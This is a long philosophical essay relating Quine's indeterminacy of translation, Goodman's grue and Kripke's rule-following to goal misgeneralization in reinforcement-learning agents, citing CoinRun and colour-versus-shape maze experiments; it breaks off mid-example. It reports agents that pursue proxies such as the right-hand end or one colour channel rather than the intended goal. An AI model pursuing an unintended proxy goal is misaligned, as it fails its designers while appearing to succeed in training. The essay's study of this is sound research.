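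The main difference from Quine's case is that anyone can build levels in which reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end require different behaviour, whereas a linguist cannot point to a rabbit without also pointing to undetached rabbit parts. Quine's second premise therefore fails in the coin case, because the two descriptions fit all the agent's behaviour in training but do not both fit all its dispositions.

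Someone could still defend the coin description by attributing a false belief to the agent. Perhaps the agent pursues the coin but believes it is at the right-hand end, even when a coin is in plain view elsewhere. The false belief compensates for the change of goal, much as one adjustment compensates for another in Quine's translation manuals. With a suitable belief, the coin description fits the agent's behaviour in every level.

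The agent's behavior fits a desire for the coin only if we also attribute an implausible belief to the agent. Since the agent of Shah and colleagues did about equally well with the coin invisible, its supposed belief about the coin's position would have to ignore the sight of the coin. Quine himself advises translators that, beyond a certain point, a speaker's silliness is less likely than a bad translation. By the same reasoning, if an agent is always wrong about where the coin is, it probably isn't looking for the coin.

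Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, rejects a similar move in translation. G. J. Massey had constructed a translation manual on which speakers lie whenever an ordinary translator would take them to be telling the truth. Bostrom replies that a whole community of constant liars is psychologically very unlikely, and that we should ascribe to speakers the beliefs it is plausible for them to have. This reply also works against the constantly mistaken coin-seeker if plausibility is evidence about the agent and not just a convenience for the observer. A strict follower of Quine would deny that it is such evidence. But an observer can also reinterpret the goals of any person or animal by changing the beliefs ascribed to them, so this possibility gives no special reason to doubt that an agent trained on coinciding goals has one of them.

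### Green, grue and the right-hand end

Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), matches the coin case more closely. An object is grue if it is green and examined before some future time t, or if it is blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first examined after t, which would have to be blue to be grue. Goodman asked what justifies expecting them to be green.

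Likewise, "goes for the coin" and "goes for the right-hand end" both describe what the agent does in CoinRun's 100,000 training levels, but they predict different behaviour in a level where the coin is elsewhere. One can also invent a more artificial rival in Goodman's style, such as "goes for the coin in the first 100,000 levels and for the left-hand wall in all later ones". Few people would take this seriously, just as few people expect blue emeralds. But going for the right-hand end is not artificial in this way, so an observer who dismisses grue as a strange predicate cannot dismiss that goal for the same reason.

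Grue is a case of underdetermination. An emerald still in the ground already has a colour, but the miner lacks evidence of what it is. In the gavagai case, by contrast, rival translations are supposed to remain even after every possible observation of the speakers has been made. The coin case is like grue in this respect, because a single well-chosen level can count strongly against one of the hypotheses.

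Unlike an emerald's colour, which does not depend on anyone's reasoning about emeralds, the agent's behaviour in new levels depends on how its training extended a pattern that could be extended in more than one way. Goodman's puzzle therefore arises both for the observer who predicts the agent's behaviour and for the learning process that produced the agent. The learner's inductive bias determines how the pattern is extended, whether or not an observer would think the result reasonable.

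### Coins, coin stages and undetached coin parts

True counterparts of Quine's rivals are easy to construct. Three candidates for the agent's goal are:

- to touch a coin,
- to touch a coin stage,
- to touch an undetached part of a coin, such as its left half.

Suppose each goal gives a reward of 10 on the step when the character first makes the required contact, and 0 on every other step. The character cannot touch any one of a coin, a stage of the coin, and an undetached part of the coin without touching the other two. The three rules therefore assign the same number to every step in every possible level. If a goal is a reward function, these are three descriptions of one goal. The three rules are closer to each other than the plain and shaped rewards are, since those two give different numbers for some steps.

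Showing the agent only half a coin would not separate the goal of reaching a coin from the goal of reaching an undetached coin part. If an experimenter put half a coin in a level and the agent went for it, this would suggest that coin fragments attract the agent, but a half that is no longer part of a coin is not an undetached part. If the experimenter instead hid half of a whole coin behind a wall, the visible half would still be attached and the whole coin would still be there.

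Other experiments can distinguish the goal of touching a coin from goals that only sound like Quine's rival translations. An agent that wanted to touch as many undetached coin parts as possible might prefer a large coin to a small one. An agent that wanted to touch as many coin stages as possible would stay in contact with the coin if the game did not end the level at the first touch. These are different reward functions, and behaviour could reveal them, but it could not reveal a difference between touching a coin and touching at least one undetached part of one.

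Training also affects the two rivalries differently. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some training levels, the agents saw the coin apart from the right-hand end. No arrangement of coins could have separated the coin from its undetached parts. The same question about coin parts therefore arises for an agent trained from the start on randomly placed coins as for one trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. So inscrutability of reference cannot explain what is peculiar about goals that coincide in training.

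Quine's indeterminacy also affects people as much as networks. Someone who wants a coin can be redescribed as wanting a coin stage, a brief temporal part of a coin, if we also change what "one" and "the same" mean to match. A proxy function, which maps each object to another, can do the same for everything the person wants. Quine accepts this and says that, with enough ingenuity, one could attribute unheard-of views to a compatriot and still fit everything they would say. If such rival descriptions showed that the CoinRun agent had no goal, they would also show that its designers had none.

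There may not be two hypotheses here at all. Quine considers the protest that two systems which agree on all possible evidence are in an important sense one system in different words, and he calls it "fair enough", apart from its glib use of the notion of meaning. He thinks the conflict looks real in translation because people compare single sentences and forget the rest of the translation manual. The same is true of the agent's goal. "Coin" and "undetached coin part" are not interchangeable in English, since a coin has many undetached parts, but the two complete accounts of what the agent is trying to touch agree in every level of the game.

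### Can counting separate the rivals?

Gareth Evans argued in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that Quine had looked at too little of the speakers' language. A good theory of the language should explain how speakers understand "gavagai" in combination with other words, such as a local word for white. If "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts, we would expect speakers to accept "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white tail, because the tail is a white part. Suppose they accept it only when the rabbit as a whole is white. Someone who defends the rabbit-part translation then has to say that the word for white means something like "part of a white animal". But speakers also use that word of huts and clouds, and Evans thought that its meaning there should explain its use with "gavagai" too. Translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" gives the right results without this adjustment.

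An agent has no words to combine, but counting could play a similar role. In a version of the game with several coins in each level, an agent might learn to collect exactly two and then stand still, whatever the size of the coins and however long it touches each one. If it were counting undetached coin parts, it should stop during the first coin, which already has a left half and a right half. A defender of the parts description can change what counting means and reply that the agent counts only parts that belong to different coins.

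The response fits the behaviour, but its appeal to parts is unnecessary. To know when to add one to its count, the agent must track which parts make up one coin, and then it could simply count coins. The case against the rival is stronger if the same ability works for other objects. Suppose the agent can also collect exactly two keys or two gems, and that it learned to count with coins and applied this to keys without further training. The simplest explanation is that it has a single ability to count objects. The rival account can still cover every case by saying that the agent counts parts of different wholes, but it needs the notion of a whole every time.

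Quine had answered replies of this sort before Evans published his. Readers had suggested screens and other devices that might show the speaker which thing the linguist meant. In a passage Bostrom quotes from the 1970 paper, Quine says that such aids give at most an indirect hint about which hypotheses would work out most naturally. One could then say either that the choice was never open or that it was open and the linguist found a practical reason for choosing. Quine calls the issue between these two descriptions "palpably unreal". Bostrom disagrees, because he thinks there is a real question whether an account of meaning that includes such considerations is the right one.

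Evans has the stronger argument when the structure of an agent's behaviour needs explaining. An ability that transfers from coins to keys is a fact about the agent, and an account that treats the transfer as an accident explains less. But his argument does not apply to the agents in the original experiment. Their levels contain a single coin and end when the agent first touches it, and the networks of Langosco and colleagues had no memory, so they could not keep a running count. Such an agent does nothing with coins that would require it to distinguish one coin from two touches of the same coin. There may be a further fact about whether it pursues coins or undetached coin parts, but its behaviour gives us no reason to look for one.

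### Indeterminacy or ordinary underdetermination?

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in the late 1960s that Quine had found nothing special about translation, since every science has theories that go beyond the evidence. Physicists do not conclude from this that there is no fact about electrons, so linguists need not conclude that there is no fact about meaning. M. G. Yoes reports a similar complaint, that "meaning" should be allowed as a theoretical term like those of other sciences. On this view, indeterminacy follows only because Quine restricted the evidence to behaviour, which is surprising because he was famous for criticising such restrictions.

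*Word and Object* already contains part of an answer. Quine says there that sameness of meaning is worse off than truth in physics. A physicist works within a theory when asking whether a sentence is true, and keeps that theory while looking for the answer. But people ask what a foreigner's remark means without first choosing a translation manual, and two manuals that fit all the behaviour may give contrary answers. In his later reply to Chomsky, Quine said that the indeterminacy of translation is additional to the underdetermination of physics. Even if the whole truth about nature were settled, he thought, the choice between manuals would still be open.

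This gives a test that is much easier to apply to a trained network than to a person, because researchers have all of the network's weights and the program that runs it. From these they can calculate the probability of every action it would take on any screen, including one from a level that nobody has built. These probabilities settle whether the agent would go to the coin or past it. Someone who has seen only the training levels doesn't know the answer, but this is the ordinary underdetermination that Chomsky described. The calculations leave open the choice between a coin and an undetached coin part, and Quine's additional indeterminacy, if it exists at all, would apply to that choice.

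The test settles what the agent would do. Inferring what the agent is pursuing requires a further premise, and someone who doubts that behaviour ever determines a goal will reject that premise. But that person cannot rely on Quine's argument alone, because Quine allows dispositions as evidence and the dispositions here favour one description.

Bostrom argues that underdetermination does not by itself lead to indeterminacy. Two theories that predict the same observations may still work in different ways, and a speaker's formulations may show which of them the speaker has in mind. There may also be psychological reasons to think that the speaker holds one and not the other. Similarly, two networks might produce the same behaviour by different means. Quine excluded such internal differences between speakers because he was studying a language that people share. No community taught the CoinRun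 agent a shared usage, so his reason does not obviously apply to differences inside a network.

### Observations and degrees

Stuart Armstrong, who also led the CoinRun study with the crude baseline policy, has argued that gavagai poses no real problem for an observer with enough data. He supposes that some symbol in the speaker's brain is active when the speaker says the word. At first, "gavagai" could mean that a rabbit is there or that a storm is coming. With more observations, the symbol will turn out to predict one better than the other, so experience can decide between these translations.

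The argument succeeds against the storm translation, but Quine's case doesn't depend on it. The speaker would assent to "Gavagai?" in different situations under the two translations, so stimulus meaning alone distinguishes them. For undetached rabbit parts, Armstrong counts the two meanings as synonymous if no experiment in any environment the speaker would typically meet can separate them. He thereby stipulates that there is nothing to discover about which one the speaker has in mind, which is close to what Quine says about complete manuals that never disagree over the evidence.

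In the coin case, the result of applying this criterion depends entirely on which environments count as typical. If only the training levels do, "coin" and "right-hand end" are synonymous, because no experiment within those levels separates them, but if levels with coins elsewhere also count, they are not. Armstrong also sees a difficulty with testing in very unusual situations. If a speaker in such a situation applied the word to a rabbit but not to an undetached rabbit part, an observer could still wonder whether the word had always meant this or the speaker had just extended it. The same doubt arises about an agent in the first level that separates the coin from the right-hand end, although if the agent is a network with fixed weights, the extension cannot be a result of new learning.

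He also suggests looking at the speaker's other internal variables. One might correspond to being part of an animal and another to being undetached. If both became active along with the symbol for "gavagai", this would be some evidence for the translation "undetached rabbit part". Quine would reject this evidence because it is private to one nervous system, but an investigator who wants to explain a single network need not.

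Bostrom thinks that indeterminacy comes in degrees, and he proposes two ways to measure it. The first is how much of the language it affects, which might include everyday remarks or only highly theoretical sentences or obscure philosophical statements. The second is how much people would have to change their notion of meaning to remove the inconsistency. Quine's remedy, on which a sentence has a meaning only relative to a translation manual, is drastic. A smaller change, such as treating a few expressions as ambiguous, might be enough. In that case, Bostrom would say that people had been somewhat confused about what "meaning" means and that there was no indeterminacy.

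He thinks the indeterminacy of translation is "at worst of a modest degree", though he makes clear that this is an opinion and not a result. He also says that nobody has given a good argument for or against Quine's thesis.

By his second measure, the coin case needs very little repair, because we only have to specify the range of situations in which an agent pursues the coin. We can keep the notion of a goal, much as we kept the notion of motion after learning that we have to say what a thing is moving relative to.

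Degrees of indeterminacy are easy to confuse with mixed behaviour. When a mouse trained by Abdel Sadek and colleagues reached the cheese in only some positions, there was a definite fact about which positions those were, and an observer who knew them all would have no rival hypotheses left about its behaviour in that maze. It may be unclear in how many positions a mouse must reach the cheese before "pursues the cheese" applies to it, but this is ordinary vagueness in a phrase, like the vagueness about how many trees make a forest.

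### Comparisons between networks and gavagai

Writers on machine learning have compared trained networks with Quine's speaker or his linguist, usually without asking whether the rival interpretations could be told apart. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, a 2026 translation of a 2024 French article, uses image classification as its main example. Every wolf in a system's training photographs stood in snow, and the system came to label snowy landscapes as wolves. The article concludes that the machine faces the inscrutability of reference and may keep treating "wolf" as the name for snow for a long time. It also compares the engineers to the linguist, because they have difficulty working out what the machine designates.

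A photograph of a wolf on grass, or of snow with no wolf, would help show whether the classifier responds to wolves or to snow. "Wolf" and "snow" are therefore like the coin and the right-hand end, and unlike the rabbit and its undetached parts. The article comes close to this distinction when it says that the machine will persist if it has nothing else to go on, but does not draw it. It even describes LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an image led a classifier to its answer, with the choice between a husky and a wolf as an example. If such a method can show that the snow produced the answer, what the classifier responds to is not inscrutable.

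The article also changes Quine's list of rivals. It suggests that "gavagai" might refer to the rabbit's ears, whiskers or head, or to the animal in a particular position. A linguist could easily test several of these by asking about a rabbit whose ears are hidden or one that is lying down. Quine chose rabbit stages and undetached parts of any kind because no such test would help. The article's broader claim, that nobody will ever fully explain a neural network by stating rules, draws on Wittgenstein as well, who held that a rule cannot determine its own application. The confusion about wolves and snow removes one support for that claim but does not refute it.

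*Concept Alignment* cites the wolf classifier in its introduction as a case in which a machine and its users share a word but not a concept. It later presents the gavagai argument and says that infinitely many referents would perfectly fit any evidence from the speaker's behaviour. It does not mention that the wolf classifier differs because the right photographs would expose the mismatch. It also moves between saying that language underdetermines meaning and saying that meaning is indeterminate, two claims that Chomsky accused Quine of conflating.

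It proposes that people should judge whether a machine understands them by its conceptual structure, not its use of language. For wolves and snow, further behaviour would be enough to reveal the problem. For rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, the proposal works only if Quine's third premise is false, so that structure inside the speaker can determine what the speaker means when behaviour cannot.

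Armstrong, who also compares the speaker's brain symbol with a variable in a neural network, comes nearest to the distinction. He treats storms and undetached rabbit parts differently because observations can rule out storms but not undetached rabbit parts. But he describes the difficulty with rabbit parts as a limit on what experiments can show in practice. For the coin and the right-hand end, moving the coin removes that practical obstacle.

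## The answer from what the network would do

An agent that has only ever seen coins at the right-hand end of the level may already be disposed to run past a coin in the middle. If it is, one can argue that it was pursuing the right-hand end all along and that a test level would only reveal this. The argument has four steps:

1. When training ends, the network's weights stop changing.
2. With its weights fixed, the network gives a probability for every action on every observation.
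3. The weights therefore already determine how the agent would behave in a separating level, whether or not anybody builds one.
4. That behaviour determines which goal the agent has.

The first three steps hold for the agents in these experiments, with some qualifications. The fourth is harder to defend because there are many separating levels, and an agent's behaviour may fit one goal in some of them and the other goal in the rest.

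### What the fixed weights determine

Some agents keep learning while they are in use, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did in levels that gave it no reward. Their weights keep changing, but we can still ask what such an agent would do in a separating level with the weights it has at a particular moment. The answer may differ a day later. The agent may also learn during a long test, in which case its behaviour late in the test depends on the test as well as the training.

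The argument involves probabilities because these policies choose their actions partly by chance. Suppose an agent at a fork in a maze turns towards the cheese with a probability of 0.9. It will turn the other way in about one run in ten, so a single run can mislead an observer, but the probability was 0.9 before any run took place. If the probability were 0.5, it would be just as definite a fact that the agent favours neither direction.

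A network without memory, like those of Langosco and colleagues, always gives the same probabilities for the same screen. The response of a network with memory can also depend on earlier screens, so the argument has to cover every sequence of observations, and the experimenter has to specify what the network has already seen as well as what the level contains.

The third step holds despite these qualifications. The weights, the rules of the game and the contents of the agent's memory already fix the chance of each outcome in a new level. But an experimenter can misjudge which goals would lead to different behavior in that level.

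### A red line and a yellow gem

In CoinRun, one goal concerns an object and the other a place. Langosco and colleagues also built mazes in which both goals concern how an object looks. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze. "Reach the yellow object" and "reach the line" coincided in training because the line was the only yellow object. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line.

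The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The experimenters left out cases where it could reach the gem only by passing through the red line, and they report that it occasionally got stuck in a corner. If behaviour in a separating level determines the goal, this agent had been pursuing yellow things rather than lines. We can't tell from the training reward whether that was a mistake, because the reward covered neither red lines nor yellow gems. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines.

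Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this experiment with the original code and found a problem. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. The largest mazes have 25 squares on each side, so each square is only two or three pixels wide after shrinking. In a sample of 100 such mazes, the shrinking removed the line from the agent's view about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. The gem and the original line were also slightly different shades of yellow.

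When the agent cannot see the line in a maze, it is not choosing between a line and a gem. Its weights still determine where it goes, but its route is poor evidence of how it responds to colour and shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore regard the original result as relatively weak. They suggest that the agent may also have learned a routine, such as following the left-hand wall, that would help it find a goal it could not see.

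### A smaller maze and a hundred agents

They built a simpler maze to remove these difficulties. The maze is always five squares by five and has no dead ends, so the agent can reach either object without stepping on the other. They redrew the lines and gems in eight pure colours and made sure the agent could see their shapes. In the tests, reaching either object ends the episode. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and run more than 10 million test episodes.

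They measured how often each agent reached one object before the other, and the average length of its episodes, which indicates whether it is still competent. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, while an agent that moved at random took 96.

An agent heading for one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. To measure how often, they put an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, much as Langosco and colleagues had done with an invisible coin. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so they count an agent that reaches an object first in 80 percent of episodes as having a full preference for it.

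The first experiment used 100 agents, all trained to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. The training runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. The experimenters tested every agent in the same 1,000 new mazes. When the mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, most agents remained competent and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study, but several competent agents had no preference.

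The experimenters then replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents preferred the line to the gem. All but a few agents had preferred the gem in the earlier test, so some must have switched. With a blue line, some agents were no longer competent.

Such an agent appears to seek yellow things in the red-line test, but the same network appears to seek lines in the green-line test. Both tests separate colour from shape, and an experimenter who ran only one would have no reason to suspect the other result.

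### What the agents may have been detecting

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called colour channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue. A network can therefore find a yellow line by using the red channel, the green channel or both. Training does not favour any of these, because the line is equally bright in red and green.

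Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents learned to detect the line mainly through one channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. An agent might, for example, use only the green channel and go to whatever looks most like its training line there. In that channel, a green line looks exactly like a yellow one, and a red line is invisible against a black background. The table gives the choices we would expect from this agent and from a similar one that uses only the red channel.

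| Objects in the maze | Choice of the green-channel agent | Choice of the red-channel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Gem, the only object it detects | Red line, which matches its training line |
| Green line and yellow gem | Green line, which matches its training line | Gem, the only object it detects |
| Red line and green line | Green line | Red line |

The green-channel agent seems to seek colour when the line is red and shape when the line is green, and the red-channel agent seems to do the opposite. A single description, "goes to what most resembles the training line in the green channel", covers all three of the green-channel agent's choices. Shape plays a part, since the gem is as bright in green as the green line is, so only shape distinguishes them in that channel. But the agent has no general preference between colour and shape as people would judge them.

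Several results support this explanation. If it is right, some agents should prefer the red line to the gem, but few did in the first experiment. The experimenters suspected that this was due to the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the red-line and green-line tests then gave much more similar results. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents divided roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

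The explanation also predicts that agents that prefer the green line to the red line will prefer the yellow gem to the red line. When the experimenters fitted a straight line to the two preferences across the agents, one preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56). They call the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they had expected.

Some agents do not fit the pattern. Agent-8894 (the experimenters name agents by their seeds) preferred the green line to the red line, as a green-channel agent would, but it also preferred the red line to the yellow gem. It seems to have learned something about shape that carried over from one colour to another, and a weaker preference for green.

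The behaviour of a separate group of 100 agents is harder to explain. They learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel could have shown them the goal. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in that channel, so these agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. Instead they divided roughly evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they do not know why. In other tests, some agents from this group chose the red line over a green or blue one more than 80 percent of the time, which suggests that they avoided the other line, perhaps because they treated it as a wall. An agent that avoids green might also avoid a yellow line, which contains green, and this could help explain the even division.

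The experimenters inferred from behaviour that the networks used channels, and did not examine the networks' internals. Their explanation accounts for much of the difference between agents and does better than "colour" or "shape", but it is incomplete.

### Agents that differ only in their seed

The agents in the first experiment all had the same task, training algorithm and kind of network, and they all learned to reach the line in training. They still had different preferences in the tests, so changing the random seed can be enough to produce an agent that chooses the line instead of the gem.

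To see how far such differences go, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three channels, so there are more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair, and searched the results for unusual agents. Their finds include:

- Agent-439, the only one of the 512 that was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.
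- Agent-56 and Agent-3824, which did not prefer the white line to a yellow one. They seem to have ignored the blue channel, the only one in which the two lines differ.
- Agent-2875, which did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly favoured purple lines.
- Agent-9510, which lost much of its competence when the maze contained two white lines.

Anyone who searches this many results will find some oddities by chance. Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, and the experimenters think this circle is almost certainly a statistical accident. A strong preference over 1,000 mazes, like Agent-439's, is much less likely to be due to chance.

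These differences support the first three steps of the argument. Two agents can be equally successful in training and already be disposed to act differently in a maze that neither has seen. Someone who knew everything about the training except the seed could not tell which agent was which, but there would still be a fact about how each would act. So "agents trained on yellow lines seek yellow" may be true of only some of the networks trained that way.

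The unusual agents also make inferring a goal from behaviour look less reliable. Agent-9510 reliably reached a single white line but did badly when there were two. It is hard to name a goal that explains this. A more natural explanation is that part of the network malfunctioned, but then we need a way to tell which behaviour reflects an agent's goal and which reflects a fault.

### The same problem about rules

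Philosophers have long debated whether dispositions can determine which rule a person follows. The debate centres on Saul Kripke's 1982 book about Wittgenstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses. Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about her shows that she meant addition.

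A natural reply is that she was disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked. One objection is that her dispositions cover only some numbers, because others are too large for her ever to take in. Another function could agree with addition on all the numbers she can handle and differ beyond them, and her dispositions cannot show that she means addition rather than this function.

This objection largely doesn't apply to the maze agents. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, each from 0 to 255. The number of possible images has almost 30,000 digits, but it is finite, and a network without memory gives action probabilities for every image. A rival description that differed only on other inputs would concern situations the agent could never encounter.

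Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. They argue that success on any finite set of new cases does not show that a model has acquired the rule for all further cases. They also reject the appeal to dispositions, because one can ask how anyone knows the disposition is to add rather than to follow quus.

They are right that testing an agent on eleven pairs of objects cannot show how it would respond to a twelfth. But the argument from dispositions is only that there is a fact about the twelfth pair, which can be true even if nobody knows it. Kripke's sceptic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, allows the speaker to know every fact about her mind and behaviour, and then asks whether any of those facts would make it true that she meant addition.

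The more serious objection for the maze agents is that this answer leaves no room for error. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who always forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 plus 19. We want to say that she means addition and makes a mistake, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she means some other function for which 28 is correct. In the same way, if an agent's goal is whatever it would end up doing, no agent could fail at its goal. Goal misgeneralization would then be no different from incompetence, because an agent stuck in a corner would count as pursuing the corner.

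Barman and colleagues examined models that added numbers almost perfectly at the lengths that occurred in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. They take this as a sign that the models had not learned the rule of addition, since a model that had learned it would stay accurate or get worse only gradually. Someone could also say that the models had the rule but could not carry it out on longer numbers, and the wrong answers alone do not show which view is right.

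Experimenters deal with this by checking what else the agent achieves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, scored their agents by the proxy. In the game with keys and chests they found the proxy hard to define, so they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. At most three chests were within reach in a separating level, so a mouse with more than three keys had probably put too much effort into collecting them. Experimenters can use this kind of check to tell a different goal from a fault only if someone has already thought of the goal to check for.

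### The description that fits best

Defenders of the argument can admit that a single test is not enough. They can say that an agent's goal is whichever description best fits its behaviour in all the tests taken together. The formal definition by Langosco and colleagues contains a way to calculate this. If τ is the path an agent takes and R is a possible goal, then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R).

After the test, a goal's probability is proportional to its prior probability (the weight we gave it beforehand) multiplied by the probability of the path given that goal.

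Suppose a green-channel agent meets ten mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, and goes to the gem in eight. By the 80 percent baseline, we would expect this whether it pursued yellow or used the green channel. Under either description, a given sequence of eight gems and two lines has a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2². Under "pursues lines", the probability is 0.2⁸ × 0.8², which is 4,096 times smaller.

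If the agent then meets ten mazes with a green line and a yellow gem and goes to the line in eight, "pursues yellow" now makes its choices 4,096 times less probable than "pursues lines" does. Over all twenty mazes, those two descriptions fit equally well, and the green-channel description makes the agent's choices 4,096 times more probable than either of them does. The calculation can identify this better description only after someone has proposed it.

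If nobody has specified which tests count, the result depends on the mixture of tests. "Pursues yellow" would win if more tests used red lines than green ones, and "pursues lines" would win if more used green. An experimenter could therefore change the agent's supposed goal by running one kind of test more often. Defenders of this answer can avoid the problem by considering every possible test and every possible goal, but then they have to say how much weight each one gets.

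The ten red-line mazes don't change the relative probability of "pursues yellow" and the green-channel description, so only their prior probabilities decide between them. In ordinary science this would be a temporary lack of evidence. But if having a goal consists in being best described by it, the prior is part of what makes it true that the agent has that goal. Langosco and colleagues say it is generally hard to define a useful prior over goals.

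Some prior is necessary, because without one the best description is always a trivial one. For any network, we can invent a reward function that gives a reward of 1 when the agent takes the action the network makes most probable, and 0 otherwise. No other reward function fits the network's most likely choices better, but this one only lists them. To rule it out, defenders have to prefer simple or natural descriptions. Such descriptions can predict behavior well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, a model that gave each object a single score correctly predicted which of two objects agents chose more often in almost 90 percent of pairs left out of the fitting.

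The philosopher David Lewis defended a preference of this kind in 1983. He thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others and are therefore better candidates for what people mean or intend. He called quus "worse by a disjunction" because it does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. So an interpreter choosing between addition and quus should choose addition.

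The maze agents show a problem with appealing to simplicity. People find yellow a simpler property than brightness in the green channel, but in the numbers the network receives, brightness in the green channel is simpler, because yellow is a combination of high red, high green and low blue. Defenders of this answer have to decide whose standard of simplicity applies. If they use ours, what the agent is pursuing depends partly on how people see colours. The network's own standard seems more appropriate, but to find it we would have to know how the network processes its input, as well as what it would do.

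### Giving some tests more weight

A different reply is that some separating levels are more relevant than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal about addition that Jared Warren made in 2020. On his view, a person means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the great majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing such as drink or exhaustion is interfering with her thinking. An answer she gives when drunk does not count, so the account leaves room for mistakes.

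A version for the maze agents could leave out tests in which the agent cannot see one of the objects or no longer acts competently. Experimenters can check for both conditions without assuming anything about the agent's goal. This would exclude many of the mazes in the original red-line experiment and some of the strangest behaviour of Agent-2875 and Agent-9510.

It would not settle whether a green-channel agent seeks colour or shape. Such an agent can be competent in both the red-line and green-line tests, so neither is abnormal. Giving more weight to the test closer to training would not help if we measure distance by the change in colour values, because the two tests are then equally far from training. The experimenters made the yellow line red by changing its green channel from 255 to 0, and made it green by changing its red channel from 255 to 0.

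Choosing the red-line test as the relevant one because the agent really seeks colour would assume the answer that the test was supposed to provide. The encyclopedia raises a similar difficulty for Warren. His normal situations must guarantee that a person who gives the sum is answering correctly by her own rule, and it is hard to see how they could unless we assume that her rule is addition.

Designers can choose more practically by giving weight to the levels that the agent will meet in use. This is sensible when they want to know whether the agent will do its job, but it makes the agent's goal depend on the designers' plans. If a company decided to use a green-channel agent in mazes with green lines instead of red ones, the agent's goal would change from colour to shape, even though its weights had stayed the same.

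### A goal that nobody had thought of

Defenders can also say that colour and shape were the wrong candidates, and that there was always a fact about the agent, which concerned the green channel. If two people argue over whether a distant animal is a dog or a wolf, they may both be wrong because it is a fox, but there is still a fact about what the animal is.

This is the most convincing of the three replies, because the experimenters used the green-channel description to predict something beyond the tests that suggested it. They expected an agent's choice between a red and a green line to be related to its choice between a gem and a red line, and it was. But anyone who asks whether the agent was pursuing yellow things or lines now has to accept that it was pursuing neither, at least as people use those words.

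The same could be true in CoinRun. If a competent agent repeatedly runs past a coin in plain view, we have good reason to deny that it pursues coins, but less reason to say what it does pursue. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might be going to the tall wall at the end of the level, which might explain the behaviour equally well as moving right. They favour moving right only because of a further test with a wall the character could pass through. An agent's dispositions can therefore rule out the intended goal while remaining consistent with several proxies.

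Defenders also cannot assume that a better description always exists. The weights determine the network's response to every possible image, but there may be no short description of a goal that fits all those responses. The channel account only partly explains Agent-8894 and the agents trained on red lines. A better account of them may exist, or their behaviour may depend on so many details of the image that no goal describes it well. In the second case, defenders could call the whole list of responses a goal, but then a network with random weights would have a goal too. Otherwise, they have to accept that some agents have definite dispositions but no definite goal.

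A short description that fits every response may still leave something out. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes a network that correctly tells cats from dogs. Its behaviour may conform equally well to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. Pictures of cats with floppy ears could distinguish these rules. But the paper adds that several networks may conform to the same rules while processing their inputs in very different ways. Two maze agents could give the same probabilities for every image, even if one locates the line and plans a route to it while the other uses a vast collection of separate responses to patterns. Anyone who holds that dispositions determine an agent's goal has to say that these two agents have the same goal.

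## The answer from what is inside the network

Two networks can choose the same actions in every training level and still compute them from different features of the screen. One might locate the coin and steer towards it, while the other locates the wall at the end of the level and steers towards that. The difference is in their weights, so it exists before anyone builds a level that separates the coin from the wall. On this answer, a network pursues the coin if it represents the coin and uses that representation to select its actions.

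Looking inside a network could also help answer questions that its behaviour leaves open. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred from their maze agents' behaviour that the colour channel each network used explained its choices. Examining the networks' internals could confirm or refute this explanation. It might also show whether an odd response comes from the process that usually guides the agent or from a fault.

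### Three networks in one corridor

The corridor of eleven cells shows what the answer requires. Suppose a network computes two numbers from what it observes: c, the cell that holds the coin, and w, the last cell before the right-hand wall, which is always 10. It then steps towards a target cell and stops there. Three imaginary networks choose their targets differently:

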